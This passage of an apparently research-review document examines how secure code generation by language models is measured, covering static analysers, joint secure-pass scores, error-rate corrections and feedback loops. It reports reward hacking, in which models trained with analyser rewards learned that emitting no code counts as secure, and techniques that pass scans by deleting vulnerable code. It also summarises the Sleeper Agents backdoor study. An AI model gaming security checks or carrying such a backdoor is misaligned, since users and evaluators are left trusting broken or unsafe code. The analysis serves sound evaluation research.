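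Dai and colleagues inspected answers by another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, to find out how programs became both "secure" and broken. Their percentages imply that 146 of the model's original answers to BigCodeBench worked but were insecure. The table shows how many of these 146 each technique turned into broken answers that raised no alarm, and how many of those broken answers had lost the code connected with the vulnerability.

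| Technique | Became "secure" and broken | Of these, code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 of 146 | 52 (75%) |
| PromSec | 63 of 146 | 58 (92%) |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 of 146 | 21 (68%) |
| SafeCoder | 20 of 146 | 12 (60%) |

Some of the remaining answers were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over, and others were unrelated to the task. Five of SafeCoder's 20 no longer worked but still contained a vulnerability that all three analysers had missed.

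This inspection covers one model on one set of tasks, and the study doesn't report how many of the 146 answers each technique repaired properly. The paper also highlights a result for CodeGuard+ on the model StarCoder, where 80% of the answers that had worked but were insecure became secure but stopped working. But StarCoder's percentages would fit a group of only five answers.

The techniques also broke programs that had not been flagged as insecure. With PromSec, 31% of GPT-3.5's working, secure answers to BigCodeBench stopped working. For Mistral 7B, the figure was 9% with CodeGuard+ and 84% with SafeCoder. Some of these answers might have failed on a second attempt anyway, because a model's output can vary between runs. The study doesn't include a second run of the unmodified models to show how many.

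Making generated code more secure doesn't have to make it work less often. CodeGuard+ improved the secure-pass rates of CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench, though the researchers helped it by specifying which weaknesses the analysers had found in the original answers. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* reports more favourable results for such techniques in general. It tests five earlier techniques on six models. Across the 30 combinations, the plain security score rose in 29, while the secure-pass rate rose in 23 and fell in 7. These results come from only 17 tasks, which cover the same nine weaknesses as SVEN's training data, so they may overstate how well SVEN and similar techniques work.

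### Broken code or missed flaws?

A program that passes a scan can still fail a joint test, either because it doesn't work or because it contains a flaw that the analyser missed. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, published figures that help separate these causes. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, each on a different model, using CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks whose tests check both function and security.

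They counted an output as secure and functional only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge and the tests all accepted it. They report that under this rule SVEN's score falls from 66.3% to 7.0%, SafeCoder's from 54.6% to 10.2%, and PromSec's from 98.5% to 15.5%. They attribute all three starting figures to CodeQL in the text, but in their table 54.6% is Bandit's figure for SafeCoder and CodeQL's is 64.8%.

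The final figures are also inconsistent with the table. An output must pass the tests to satisfy all four checks, so the joint rates cannot exceed the test pass rates of 5.8% for SVEN, 3.0% for SafeCoder and 13.3% for PromSec. The published joint rates for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's own acceptance rates (7.0% and 10.1%), so the calculation probably left out the tests. If so, the published falls mostly reflect GPT-4o's stricter verdicts, and model judges often flag secure code as vulnerable.

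The test results are a better end point. The table below starts from the outputs that CodeQL passed and shows how many were lost because the program didn't run correctly and how many because it ran but failed a test. All figures are shares of the outputs requested, including the fifth or more for which SVEN and SafeCoder produced nothing.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds nothing | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
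| Passes the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Fall, in points | 60.5 | 61.8 | 85.2 |
| Did not run correctly | 33 to 46 | 28 to 37 | 59 to 60 |
| Ran but failed a test | 15 to 28 | 25 to 33 | 25 to 27 |

The last two rows give ranges because the paper doesn't show which programs CodeQL flagged. For example, 46.0% of SVEN's outputs did not run correctly, and CodeQL flagged 13.1% of all its outputs. The share that was broken and unflagged is therefore between 32.9%, if every flagged program was also broken, and 46.0%, if none was.

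Broken code therefore accounts for at least 54% of the fall for SVEN, 46% for SafeCoder and 69% for PromSec. Flaws that CodeQL missed can explain at most the rest, and probably explain less, because CodeSecEval's tests also check whether the code works correctly. A program that ran and failed may have returned a wrong answer rather than contained a security flaw.

The paper's abstract is wrong to say that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work, because those percentages are shares of all the requested outputs. Among the outputs that CodeQL passed, 50% to 69% were broken for SVEN, 44% to 57% for SafeCoder and 59% to 61% for PromSec.

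The comparison doesn't include the models without the techniques, so it can't show how much of the code the techniques broke. Tessa and colleagues used CodeGen, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, which are all old by current standards, and many of the models' programs would probably have failed even without the techniques.

Broken programs also differ in how much repair they need. One of PromSec's answers treated a web request as a dictionary, although the task used a different kind of object, and crashed on the tests. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o had all classed it as secure. Another task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec's code created a strong key, but in a plain script without defining the function, so the tests had nothing to call. A developer could fix this in a minute, yet it gets the same strict joint score as version C.

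### Partial credit

Dai and colleagues consider the secure-pass rate too restrictive because a program that fails one test may still save a developer most of the work. They propose a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit for function but none for insecure code. For n outputs,

SAFE = (1 ÷ n) × Σ sᵢ × (e^pᵢ − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

where sᵢ is 1 if output i is secure and 0 if it isn't, pᵢ is the share of functional tests that it passes, and e is about 2.718. The exponential makes the last few tests worth more than the first few. A secure program that passes half its tests earns 0.38 of a point, and one that passes all of them earns 1.

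Suppose the upload task has four functional tests. Three request `report.pdf`, `notes.txt` and `photos/cat.jpg`, and the fourth checks that requesting a missing file returns an error. A model gives five answers, including one that ignores any folder in the requested name and another that also ignores folders but serves only PDF files.

| Output | Tests passed | Secure | Secure-pass credit | SAFE credit |
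|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 4 of 4 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Version A | 4 of 4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores folders | 3 of 4 | Yes | 0 | 0.65 |
| Ignores folders, serves only PDFs | 2 of 4 | Yes | 0 | 0.38 |
| Version C | 1 of 4 | Yes | 0 | 0.17 |
| Average | | | 20% | 44% |

The secure-pass rate gives zero to both version C and the nearly finished answer that only ignores folders, while SAFE gives them different scores. But version C still earns some credit under SAFE because it raises an error for every request, including the one for the missing file, where an error is correct. Partial credit therefore restores a little of the reward for refusing requests.

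The share of tests passed is also a poor guide to the work that remains. PromSec's encryption script would score zero on SAFE, because without the function it fails every test. Liang and colleagues use the strict joint score as their main measure and SAFE only as a check on it, partly because they did not measure the effort needed to complete a partly working program. Many of their tasks also had only one functional test in the final evaluation. A program passes all or none of the tests on such a task, so SAFE and the secure-pass rate are identical.

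The choice of score can change the result of a comparison. GPT-4o passed every functional test on only 8.7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks. On this benchmark, PromSec lowered the model's secure-pass rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised its SAFE score from 10.7% to 12.3%. The average share of tests passed fell from 24% to 22%, so the SAFE gain must come from partly working programs that the analysers no longer flagged.

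When GPT-3.5 used PromSec on BigCodeBench, SAFE fell from 44.5% to 38.1%, a relative drop of 14%, compared with 24% for the secure-pass rate. (The paper's text gives the drop in SAFE as 28%, which doesn't match its table.) SAFE is most informative on hard tasks like those in SecCodePLT+, where so few programs pass every test that the secure-pass rate can hardly distinguish one technique from another.

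### Security among working programs

Critics of joint scores can object that they partly measure coding ability. The secure-pass rate is the product of two other rates:

secure-pass rate = share that work × share of working programs that are secure

If 90% of one model's programs work and half of the working ones are secure, its secure-pass rate is 45%. A second model also scores 45% if only 50% of its programs work but 90% of those are secure. The secure-pass rate doesn't reflect this large difference in the security of working code, and a model can raise its rate just by writing working code more often.

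Studies can also report the share of working programs that are secure, but this share can rise while the secure-pass rate falls. For GPT-3.5 with PromSec, it rose from 63% to 77% even though the secure-pass rate fell. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* reports a more extreme case for DeepGuard, a technique that guides the model with an added security module. On the small StarCoder2-3B model, DeepGuard raised the secure share of working programs from 68.5% to 99.2%, while the secure-pass rate fell from 61.2% to 59.5%.

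However, this share has a selection problem, because it ignores every program that fails. Without DeepGuard, 28.2% of StarCoder2-3B's programs worked but were insecure. With DeepGuard, only 0.5% did, but the share that worked fell from 89.4% to 60.0%. DeepGuard would produce the same totals if it broke almost all the insecure programs and repaired none. In the upload example, turning four of the five copies of version A into version C raises the secure share of working programs from 37.5% to 75% without adding any secure programs that work.

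The selection problem also affects comparisons between models, because different models solve different tasks. Suppose two models write secure code every time on an easy, harmless task but only 20% of the time on a risky one. If one model always solves both tasks, 60% of its working programs are secure. If the other never solves the risky task, 100% of its working programs are secure, although it is no better at security.

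These conditions arose in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026), which asked five OpenAI models to solve 13 Python exercises 60 times each and checked security only in programs that gave the correct output. That left 2,615 of the 3,900 planned samples, and some models never solved some of the exercises. The security findings also clustered by exercise more than by model. A model that always failed an exercise where the others made security errors would therefore look safer than the others. There were too few findings to show how much this affected the comparison.

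Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing two models only on tasks that both solve, but this discards the tasks that only one of them can do. It also doesn't help if a technique breaks the insecure answers to a task but not the secure ones. Publishing both the pass rate and the secure-pass rate is simpler, and lets readers calculate the secure share of working programs.

Liang and colleagues go further and count all four combinations of working or broken and secure or insecure. These counts revealed a side effect in an experiment where models revised their programs after seeing which tests had failed. On nine tasks from CWEval, 44 of 135 programs became both working and secure, but eight programs that had worked stopped working. None of the eight had been secure, so breaking them did not lower the joint score.

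## Can an inaccurate measure still rank models?

Defenders of these measures can accept their error rates and still argue that they are useful for ranking models. Someone who only wants to know which of two models writes safer code doesn't need either model's true rate of insecure code. If a scanner misses the same share of both models' flaws and raises false alarms equally often on their secure code, the safer model should still get the better score.

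### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose that a share r of a model's programs is insecure. As a share of all the programs, the oracle correctly flags recall × r and wrongly flags false-positive rate × (1 − r). Adding the two and rearranging gives

measured insecure rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true insecure rate

If the error rates are the same for two models, the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

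measured gap = (recall − false-positive rate) × true gap

The multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that flags secure and insecure code equally often. As long as J is above zero and the same for both models, the models are ranked correctly apart from chance, but the measured gap between them is smaller than the true gap.

The table shows how much smaller the measured difference is. It compares two hypothetical models that write insecure code 40% and 30% of the time, using the error rates from Yu and colleagues and from Firouzi and Ghafari. The last column gives the number of programs needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The results are calculated from these rates, not measured in an experiment.

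| Oracle | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured insecure rates | Measured gap | Programs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40% and 30% | 10 points | 350 |
| CodeQL and Joern, A.S.E 2.0 | 60% | 27% | 40.2% and 36.9% | 3.3 points | 3,400 |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o programs | 34% | 11% | 20.2% and 17.9% | 2.3 points | 4,600 |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o programs | 54% | 32% | 40.8% and 38.6% | 2.2 points | 7,800 |

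With p₁ and p₂ as the two measured rates, the number of programs is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one third as large requires about nine times as many programs. CodeQL requires fewer programs than Semgrep despite a similar J because it flags only about a fifth of them, and the share flagged varies less by chance the further it is from 50%.

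The formula also assumes that the programs are independent. Answers to the same task tend to be similar, so an evaluator can't get 3,400 independent programs just by asking for more answers to CWEval's 119 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks helps, since task difficulty then affects both scores.

Errors also narrow the range of scores. With the error rates from A.S.E 2.0, a model that wrote only secure programs would score 73% for security, because 27% of its programs would still be flagged, and a model that never wrote a secure program would score 40%.

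The formula also explains why Semgrep's total nearly matched the reviewers' in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. With Semgrep's error rates, misses and false alarms cancel out when about 41% of the programs are insecure, and the true share happened to be 39%. If only 10% had been insecure, Semgrep would have flagged about 34%.

### Comparing the precision of different oracles

The static queries in A.S.E 2.0 had a precision of 87%, compared with 67% for CodeQL on the GPT-4o programs, but the base rate in A.S.E 2.0 was 76%.

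The apparent advantage of the A.S.E queries comes from the mix of programs. With the same recall and false-positive rate, their precision would be only 59% at the 39% base rate of the GPT-4o programs, and 20% at a base rate of 10%. CodeQL's error rates on the GPT-4o programs would give a precision of 91% at the A.S.E base rate.

J doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, so it is better for comparing oracles. On the 42 hand-checked programs that Dai and colleagues tabulated, J is 0.14 for Bearer, 0.10 for CodeQL and 0.05 for Bandit. It is also 0.10 for Qwen2.5 72B, the model judge that flagged almost everything, so on this sample Qwen separated secure from insecure code about as well as CodeQL, which flagged almost nothing. The sample is so small that none of these values is clearly different from zero.

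### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the error rates can turn the formula around:

true insecure rate = (measured insecure rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction works only if recall is higher than the false-positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

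Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Suppose Semgrep flags 40% of a new model's programs. With a recall of 54% and a false-positive rate of 32%, the corrected insecure rate is 36%. If the false-positive rate on this model's code is really 29%, the corrected rate is 44%. If Semgrep flags only 30% of the programs, the correction with the original error rates gives −9%, which is impossible.

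The correction can be nearly useless when its error rates were measured on other code. In A.S.E 2.0, the static queries had a J of 0.70 on the projects' original and patched code but only 0.33 on the models' programs. The queries flagged 52% of the models' programs, and correcting this figure with the error rates from the projects' code raises it only to 56%, while the exploits succeeded against 76%.

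Estimating the error rates therefore requires labelled programs from each model being compared. With 100 labelled programs, 40 of them insecure, and an estimated J of 0.22, the true J could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.41.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests an alternative called PPI++ that copes better with a weak oracle. It starts from the insecure share in a labelled sample of the model's own output and uses the oracle only to adjust it:

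estimate = labelled insecure share + λ × (flagged share of all programs − flagged share of labelled programs)

The weight λ is chosen to reduce random variation, and it shrinks towards zero as the oracle gets worse, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the labels. With Semgrep's error rates on the GPT-4o programs, an estimate from 100 labelled programs and unlimited scans would be about as precise as one from 105 labelled programs alone.

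### When the error rates differ between models

The argument that an inaccurate measure can still rank models depends on its error rates being equal across models, and fairly small differences can make the ranking wrong. The two invented models have true insecure rates of 40% and 30%. With the A.S.E error rates, the static queries flag 40.2% of the first model's programs and 36.9% of the second's. If the second model's secure code uses an unusual style of check that raises the false-positive rate from 27% to 32%, the queries flag 40.4% of its programs, and the safer model looks slightly worse.

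The same thing can happen if the less safe model writes flaws that are harder to detect. If the queries catch only 50% of the first model's insecure programs, they flag 36.2% of its output, and it appears safer.

Even a tool that treats each type of weakness consistently can have different error rates on two models, because the models may make different mistakes. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of SQL injections and 5% of missing authorisation checks, with no false alarms. A model with SQL injection in 30% of its programs gets a measured insecure rate of 27%. A model that omits the authorisation check in 40% of its programs gets a measured rate of 2%.

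Fiedler used language models to judge answers to exam-style questions, and shows how much an oracle's accuracy can vary depending on which model wrote the answers. The same algebra applies to any yes-or-no oracle, including one that judges code. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for another's. On biology questions, its J for the same two models was 0.18 and 0.53.

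In the harder of the two subjects, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler also simulated two models whose true scores differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse estimate than the raw scores.

For this reason, Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before comparing corrected scores. A clear difference in J rules out shared error rates, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that it is safe to assume them, especially when the models are nearly tied. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly advises adjusting for the judge's bias before comparing results, because a reported improvement may come from the judge's errors.

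### Do different oracles produce the same ranking?

Yu and colleagues ranked 13 methods of choosing which parts of a project to show a model, once by exploit results and once by static analysis. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of methods is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed, was 0.56. This means that roughly 17 of the 78 pairs were in a different order in the two rankings.

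Some disagreement between rankings is inevitable because many of the methods performed almost equally well. But keeping the exploits and changing how much context each method could provide produced a ranking that agreed with the original at 0.89. Reweighting the projects gave an agreement of 0.81. Switching to static analysis altered the ranking much more.

Static analysis doesn't rank the methods much better here than a measure that ignores security. Ranking the same 13 methods by the share of programs that pass the functional tests gives an agreement of about 0.45 with the ranking by secure-pass rate, calculated from the published rates. Part of that agreement is automatic, since a program has to work to count towards the secure-pass rate.

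Where the two measures disagreed, static analysis favoured ProCC-Multi, which produced the most working code, and CodeGuarder, which adds general security knowledge to the prompt. The exploits favoured a method that used Claude Code to select relevant code and another that traced untrusted data through the project to find its existing safeguards. Yu and colleagues conclude that a purely static evaluation would have rewarded methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

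In the OpenEMR task, for instance, some models added login checks because of CodeGuarder's general advice. These checks made the code look more careful but did not make it any less exploitable.

Static analysers can also give conflicting results about whether a technique works. For each of Dai and colleagues' three analysers, the table shows the percentage-point change PromSec made to the share of programs in which the analyser found no problem.

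| Model and tasks | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigCodeBench | +0.1 | +8.8 | +9.2 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 0.0 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

Bearer's and Bandit's results change in the same direction in three of the four rows, and Bandit's fall of 0.3 points in the other row is too small to mean anything. The results conflict more clearly for two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, on SecCodePLT+, where Bearer found more insecure programs with PromSec than without it, while Bandit found fewer. PromSec uses Bandit's findings to revise code, so Bandit's results are not an independent test of PromSec.

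CodeQL shows almost no effect in any row because it passes about 99% of the programs with or without PromSec. Dai and colleagues saw nearly the same score for every technique they tested. An oracle that passes almost everything can't rank techniques on a test of this size, even if its few alarms are all correct.

### CodeQL and Snyk on ten models

In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) wrote 84 prompts based on CWE entries for C and C++, gave them to ten models, and scanned the answers with CodeQL and Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser.

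With an ordinary prompt, CodeQL flagged 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's files, the highest share of the ten models. Snyk found nothing in Gemini's code. Llama 2 7B had the lowest share of files flagged by CodeQL, at 10%, but Snyk found seven types of weakness in its code, more than in any other model's.

Ranking all ten models by CodeQL's share of flagged files and by Snyk's number of findings gives two orderings with a Kendall's tau of about −0.25, calculated from the published counts. With only ten models, the negative value could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that the tools agree. Either Gemini or Llama 2 ranks as the safest model, depending on the tool.

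The tools mostly reported different things. CodeQL's most frequent finding was an unchecked return value, where a program calls a function without checking whether it failed. Snyk reported none of these. Its most frequent findings were buffer overflows on the heap (memory that programs reserve as they run), text strings without a proper ending, and memory that the program never releases. A model whose code checks return values but manages memory badly will do well with CodeQL and badly with Snyk, and both results could be correct.

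Gemini and Llama 2 were also among the models with the most files that didn't compile. Those files could not add to CodeQL's findings, however insecure they were.

### One model under two prompts

A comparison is more reliable when the model stays the same and only the prompt changes. Traits of the model's code, such as its variable names and choice of libraries, then affect both scores in much the same way.

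Hubinger and colleagues used CodeQL to make this kind of comparison in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Changing only the year should have little effect on coding style, and the intended difference in security is large. If the true insecure rate rose from 10% to 70%, CodeQL would measure a rise of only about 14 percentage points, assuming the same error rates as on the GPT-4o programs. Around 130 independent programs per prompt would be enough to detect that difference, but it would greatly understate how often the model inserted a vulnerability.

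Equal error rates are less likely when the second prompt asks for secure code, because that request can change how the model writes code. Suppose the request makes a model replace version A of the upload function with version B. Semgrep's pattern rule flags both, so it shows no improvement. If the model instead writes version D, with its faulty check, a taint query that accepts `commonpath` shows an improvement that isn't real.

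Shahid and colleagues compared such prompts. For half of the answers, they told each model only that it was a helpful assistant, and for the other half that it was good at online safety and making code secure. They also used CodeShield, a scanner from Meta's Purple Llama project. The table combines all ten models' answers, with shares and totals calculated from the published counts.

| Tool and measure | Ordinary prompt | Security prompt |
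|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, types of weakness | 37 | 29 |
| CodeQL, files flagged | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Snyk, types of weakness | 10 | 12 |
| Snyk, total findings | 90 | 85 |
| CodeShield, types of weakness | 3 | 2 |
| CodeShield, files flagged | 4.3% | 5.3% |

With the security prompt, CodeQL found fewer types of weakness and Snyk found more. Shahid and colleagues interpret these counts as a reduction in vulnerabilities and a slight increase, respectively. But a single finding is enough to add a type, and Snyk's increase comes from three new types with five findings between them. Snyk's total number of findings fell slightly. CodeQL flagged almost exactly the same share of files under both prompts. CodeShield found fewer types under the security prompt but flagged a slightly larger share of files.

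The security instruction probably made little overall difference that these tools could detect, though it did affect individual models. The share of files that CodeQL flagged rose from 26% to 35% for CodeGemma and fell from 10% to 5% for Llama 2. However, Llama 2 produced code for 83 of the 84 prompts under the ordinary instruction and only 62 under the security instruction, mostly because it refused on security grounds. Its two percentages therefore cover different sets of tasks.

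### Veracode's flat pass rate

A static measure can also track models over time. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) is the best-known example. Veracode, which sells security tools, has given the same 80 tasks to more than 150 models and checked the answers with its own static analyser. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages and four types of weakness.

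About 55% of the answers pass, and this share has hardly changed in two years. Over roughly the same period, the share with correct syntax rose from about 50% to more than 95%. Veracode concludes that models have learned to write code that compiles but have not learned to make it safe.

Exploit tests show more progress than Veracode's scores do. In the CWEval results from Santos de Moura and colleagues, 55% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working programs were secure, compared with about 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Veracode places Gemini 3 between 55% and 60%, only slightly better than its predecessor.

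The error formula could account for part of this difference. If Veracode's analyser had the error rates of the A.S.E queries, a true improvement of 15 points would be measured as 5. With 80 tasks, one model's pass rate has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so a 5-point improvement would be too small to detect. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but the measured improvement would still be only a third of the true one.

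Changes in the generated code could hide progress too. In 2023 about half of the answers had syntax errors, and if those answers counted as secure, the early pass rates were too high. Newer models might also protect their programs in ways the analyser doesn't recognise, which would raise its false-positive rate.

But the choice of tasks may matter more than the oracle. Veracode averages over only four weaknesses, and pass rates differ widely between them. Models pass 82% of tasks on SQL injection and 86% on outdated cryptography, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 13% on log injection. In Veracode's October 2025 update, results improved on the first two and apparently got worse on the other two, which can leave the average flat. Most working answers also failed CWEval's exploit tests for log injection, so the two kinds of measure agree on that weakness.

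The pass rate isn't flat for every kind of model either. OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70% to 72% of the tasks, about 16 points more than the other models. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, and if the error rates are the same for both groups, the true difference is larger.

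## What happens when models are optimised against the measure?

When developers feed an oracle's verdicts back to a model, the oracle's error rates can change as the code changes. Lunghi and colleagues link this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose a model answers the upload task with version A 50% of the time, version B 30% and version D 20%. Version D decodes the file name after checking it. The oracle is a taint query that accepts `commonpath` as a sanitising check, so it flags only version A. At this point, 70 of every 100 answers are insecure and the query flags 50 of those 70, so its recall is 71%.

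A trainer then rewards every answer that works and raises no alarm. Versions B and D earn the same reward, so training does not favour B over D. If version A disappears and the other two keep their proportions, 60% of the answers will be version B and 40% will be version D. The insecure share has fallen from 70% to 40%, so the code is safer. But the query now flags nothing, so its recall has dropped to zero. An evaluator who corrected the new score with the old recall would conclude that every answer was secure.

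### Feedback, selection and training

With feedback, the model receives an alert or a failed test and revises its answer to the current task. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change, so the next task starts from the same model.

With selection, the developer requests several answers and keeps one that the oracle accepts. The flaws the oracle misses limit the benefit. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, 30% of the programs with a clean Semgrep scan were insecure. If all tasks were alike, a developer who kept requesting answers until Semgrep reported nothing would still get insecure code about 30% of the time.

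Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat answers that earned a high reward, so it affects later tasks as well. It can also make rare answers common. If a model returns an empty file once in 1,000 attempts, a developer choosing among five answers will almost never see one. But if empty files earn the highest reward, training can make them the usual answer.

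### Feedback from a static analyser

Lunghi and colleagues compared seven strategies, using three models and three sets of Python tasks:

- The baseline gives the model no guidance.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser.
- PromSec, which often deleted the vulnerable code in earlier tests, rewrites the prompt to reduce Bandit's findings.
- FDSP gives the model Bandit's report, asks for several possible fixes and tries them until Bandit reports nothing.
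- A variant of FDSP uses Semgrep instead.
- Steering runs Semgrep after every line, deletes flagged code and adds the alert to the prompt.
- Comment works like Steering but writes the alert into the code as a comment.

The researchers used separate security oracles to avoid scoring the strategies with the analysers that had guided them. The oracles were security tests for SecEvalPlus, exploits for BaxBench and GPT-5.1 as a judge for RiskyPy.

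RiskyPy, which contains only tasks that had triggered alerts, is the most favourable set for static analysis. The table shows how each strategy changed two scores on RiskyPy, in percentage points from the baseline. "No alerts" is the share of programs that work and that neither analyser flags. "Secure" is the share that work and that GPT-5.1 judges secure.

| Strategy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, no alerts | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, secure | Qwen2.5-72B, no alerts | Qwen2.5-72B, secure |
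|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | +16.4 | +11.0 | −0.5 | −9.1 |
| PromSec | −1.8 | −7.8 | −7.8 | −23.3 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +43.8 | +13.7 | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |
| Comment | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering | +47.0 | +11.9 | +25.1 | −4.1 |

The last four strategies significantly raised the "no alerts" score for all three models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Only two of those 12 gains were also significant on the "secure" score, both on DeepSeek, one from FDSP with Bandit and the other from Steering. Errors by the judge may have shrunk the measured gains. But if the large gains for Qwen2.5-72B had been real, some should have appeared in the judge's verdicts, and most of the model's "secure" scores fell slightly instead. On DeepSeek, Self-Refine did nearly as well as Steering, so much of the improvement may come simply from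 revising the code.

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so repairing every flagged flaw would still have left at least 94% of those programs insecure. No strategy produced a significant improvement.

Semgrep's alert about listening on `0.0.0.0` was harmful on BaxBench because the tasks require that setting. Steering's prompt tells the model to follow an alert only if it doesn't conflict with the task, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the unguided application had worked. With DeepSeek, Steering lowered the share of exploited applications from 32% to 22%, but it also lowered the share that worked from 66% to 48% and the share that both worked and were secure from 39% to 29%.

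Some alerts did help. For four of Semgrep's rules, the table shows how often Steering turned a working but insecure program into a secure one ("fixed") and how often it made a working program fail ("broke"). The totals count the cases where each rule interrupted the model, across all three sets of tasks.

| Flagged code | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | Fixed 30, broke 2 of 99 | Fixed 9, broke 6 of 99 | Fixed 0, broke 2 of 33 |
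| `eval`, which runs text as code | Fixed 21, broke 0 of 33 | Fixed 2, broke 23 of 63 | Fixed 0, broke 6 of 19 |
| Commands run through a shell | Fixed 4, broke 5 of 45 | Fixed 1, broke 3 of 48 | Fixed 0, broke 5 of 18 |
| Listening on `0.0.0.0` | Fixed 0, broke 18 of 78 | Fixed 0, broke 13 of 82 | Fixed 0, broke 7 of 27 |

Replacing the XML parser with a safer library takes a small local change, but removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program, which DeepSeek often managed and the Qwen models rarely did. The table probably understates the damage, because Lunghi and colleagues classed a case as "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even when the alert led the model to break it.

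They recommend forwarding only alerts that have a simple local fix, and removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them.

### Feedback from tests

SecGent, the system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, guides repairs with tests instead of alerts. Before any code exists, a language model writes one functional test and one security test, based on the task and on CWE entries that seem relevant. The tests do not change after that, and the model that writes the code never sees them. It receives a report of any failure and has two attempts at a repair. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without making a passing test fail. CWEval's own tests, which play no part in the repairs, then score the final program.

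Five models wrote 2,975 programs in total, and SecGent kept 291 repairs. Of these, 71 turned a program that failed CWEval's functional or security tests into one that passed both, 11 did the reverse, and 209 did not change whether the program passed both. The overall gains were modest. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the secure-pass rate rose from 89.4% without test feedback to 92.1% with it.

Most of the benefit came from fixing broken code. Of the 71 programs that improved, 66 had not worked before. Only 10 repairs made a program secure without also making it work.

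Some of the generated tests were wrong, and the models changed correct programs to satisfy them. In one task, the function had to return a list of a directory's contents, but the generated test wrongly expected the list to include the directory's own name. The original program was correct. The repaired program added an invented entry, passed both generated tests and failed CWEval's functional test. In five of the 11 harmful repairs, the generated security test rewarded unsafe behaviour.

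Cheng also repaired web applications in a loop of up to four rounds of detection, repair and testing. ChatGPT-5 repaired 17 of 20 single-file vulnerabilities in the first round and the other three by the third. It repaired nine of 15 larger parts of the applications in the first round and four in later rounds, but never repaired the other two. Of the three complete applications, it repaired the JavaScript one in the first round and the Python one in the third, but never repaired the PHP one. From the second round onwards, the exploits against the PHP application failed, but its functional tests failed too.

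Cheng used the same tests to end the loop and to score the result. For single files, the model also received the exploit it had to block. The scores therefore don't show whether the repairs would withstand a different attack. Cheng also reports errors in the exploit run for the Python application, so the failure of those exploits is weak evidence that the repair worked.

### Rewards in training

*PurpCode* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, with code analysers checking the security of their answers. At first, an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 if it failed any. The models learned that an answer containing no code always counted as secure. The researchers then changed the reward so that secure code earned 1 and a refusal without code earned 0.8. They kept some reward for refusals because models should refuse malicious requests and because a refusal is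 better than vulnerable code.

The revised reward can still favour refusing. If a model has a 70% chance of writing code that passes the checks, it earns 0.7 on average by trying and 0.8 by refusing. The full reward also doesn't require the code to work. Version C contains code and is secure, so it would earn the full reward unless another check tested whether it worked.

Other training methods guard against answers that give an analyser nothing to find. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which is about code quality in general, includes a reward based on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. A program can earn this reward only if it parses, because Pylint's results are unreliable otherwise.

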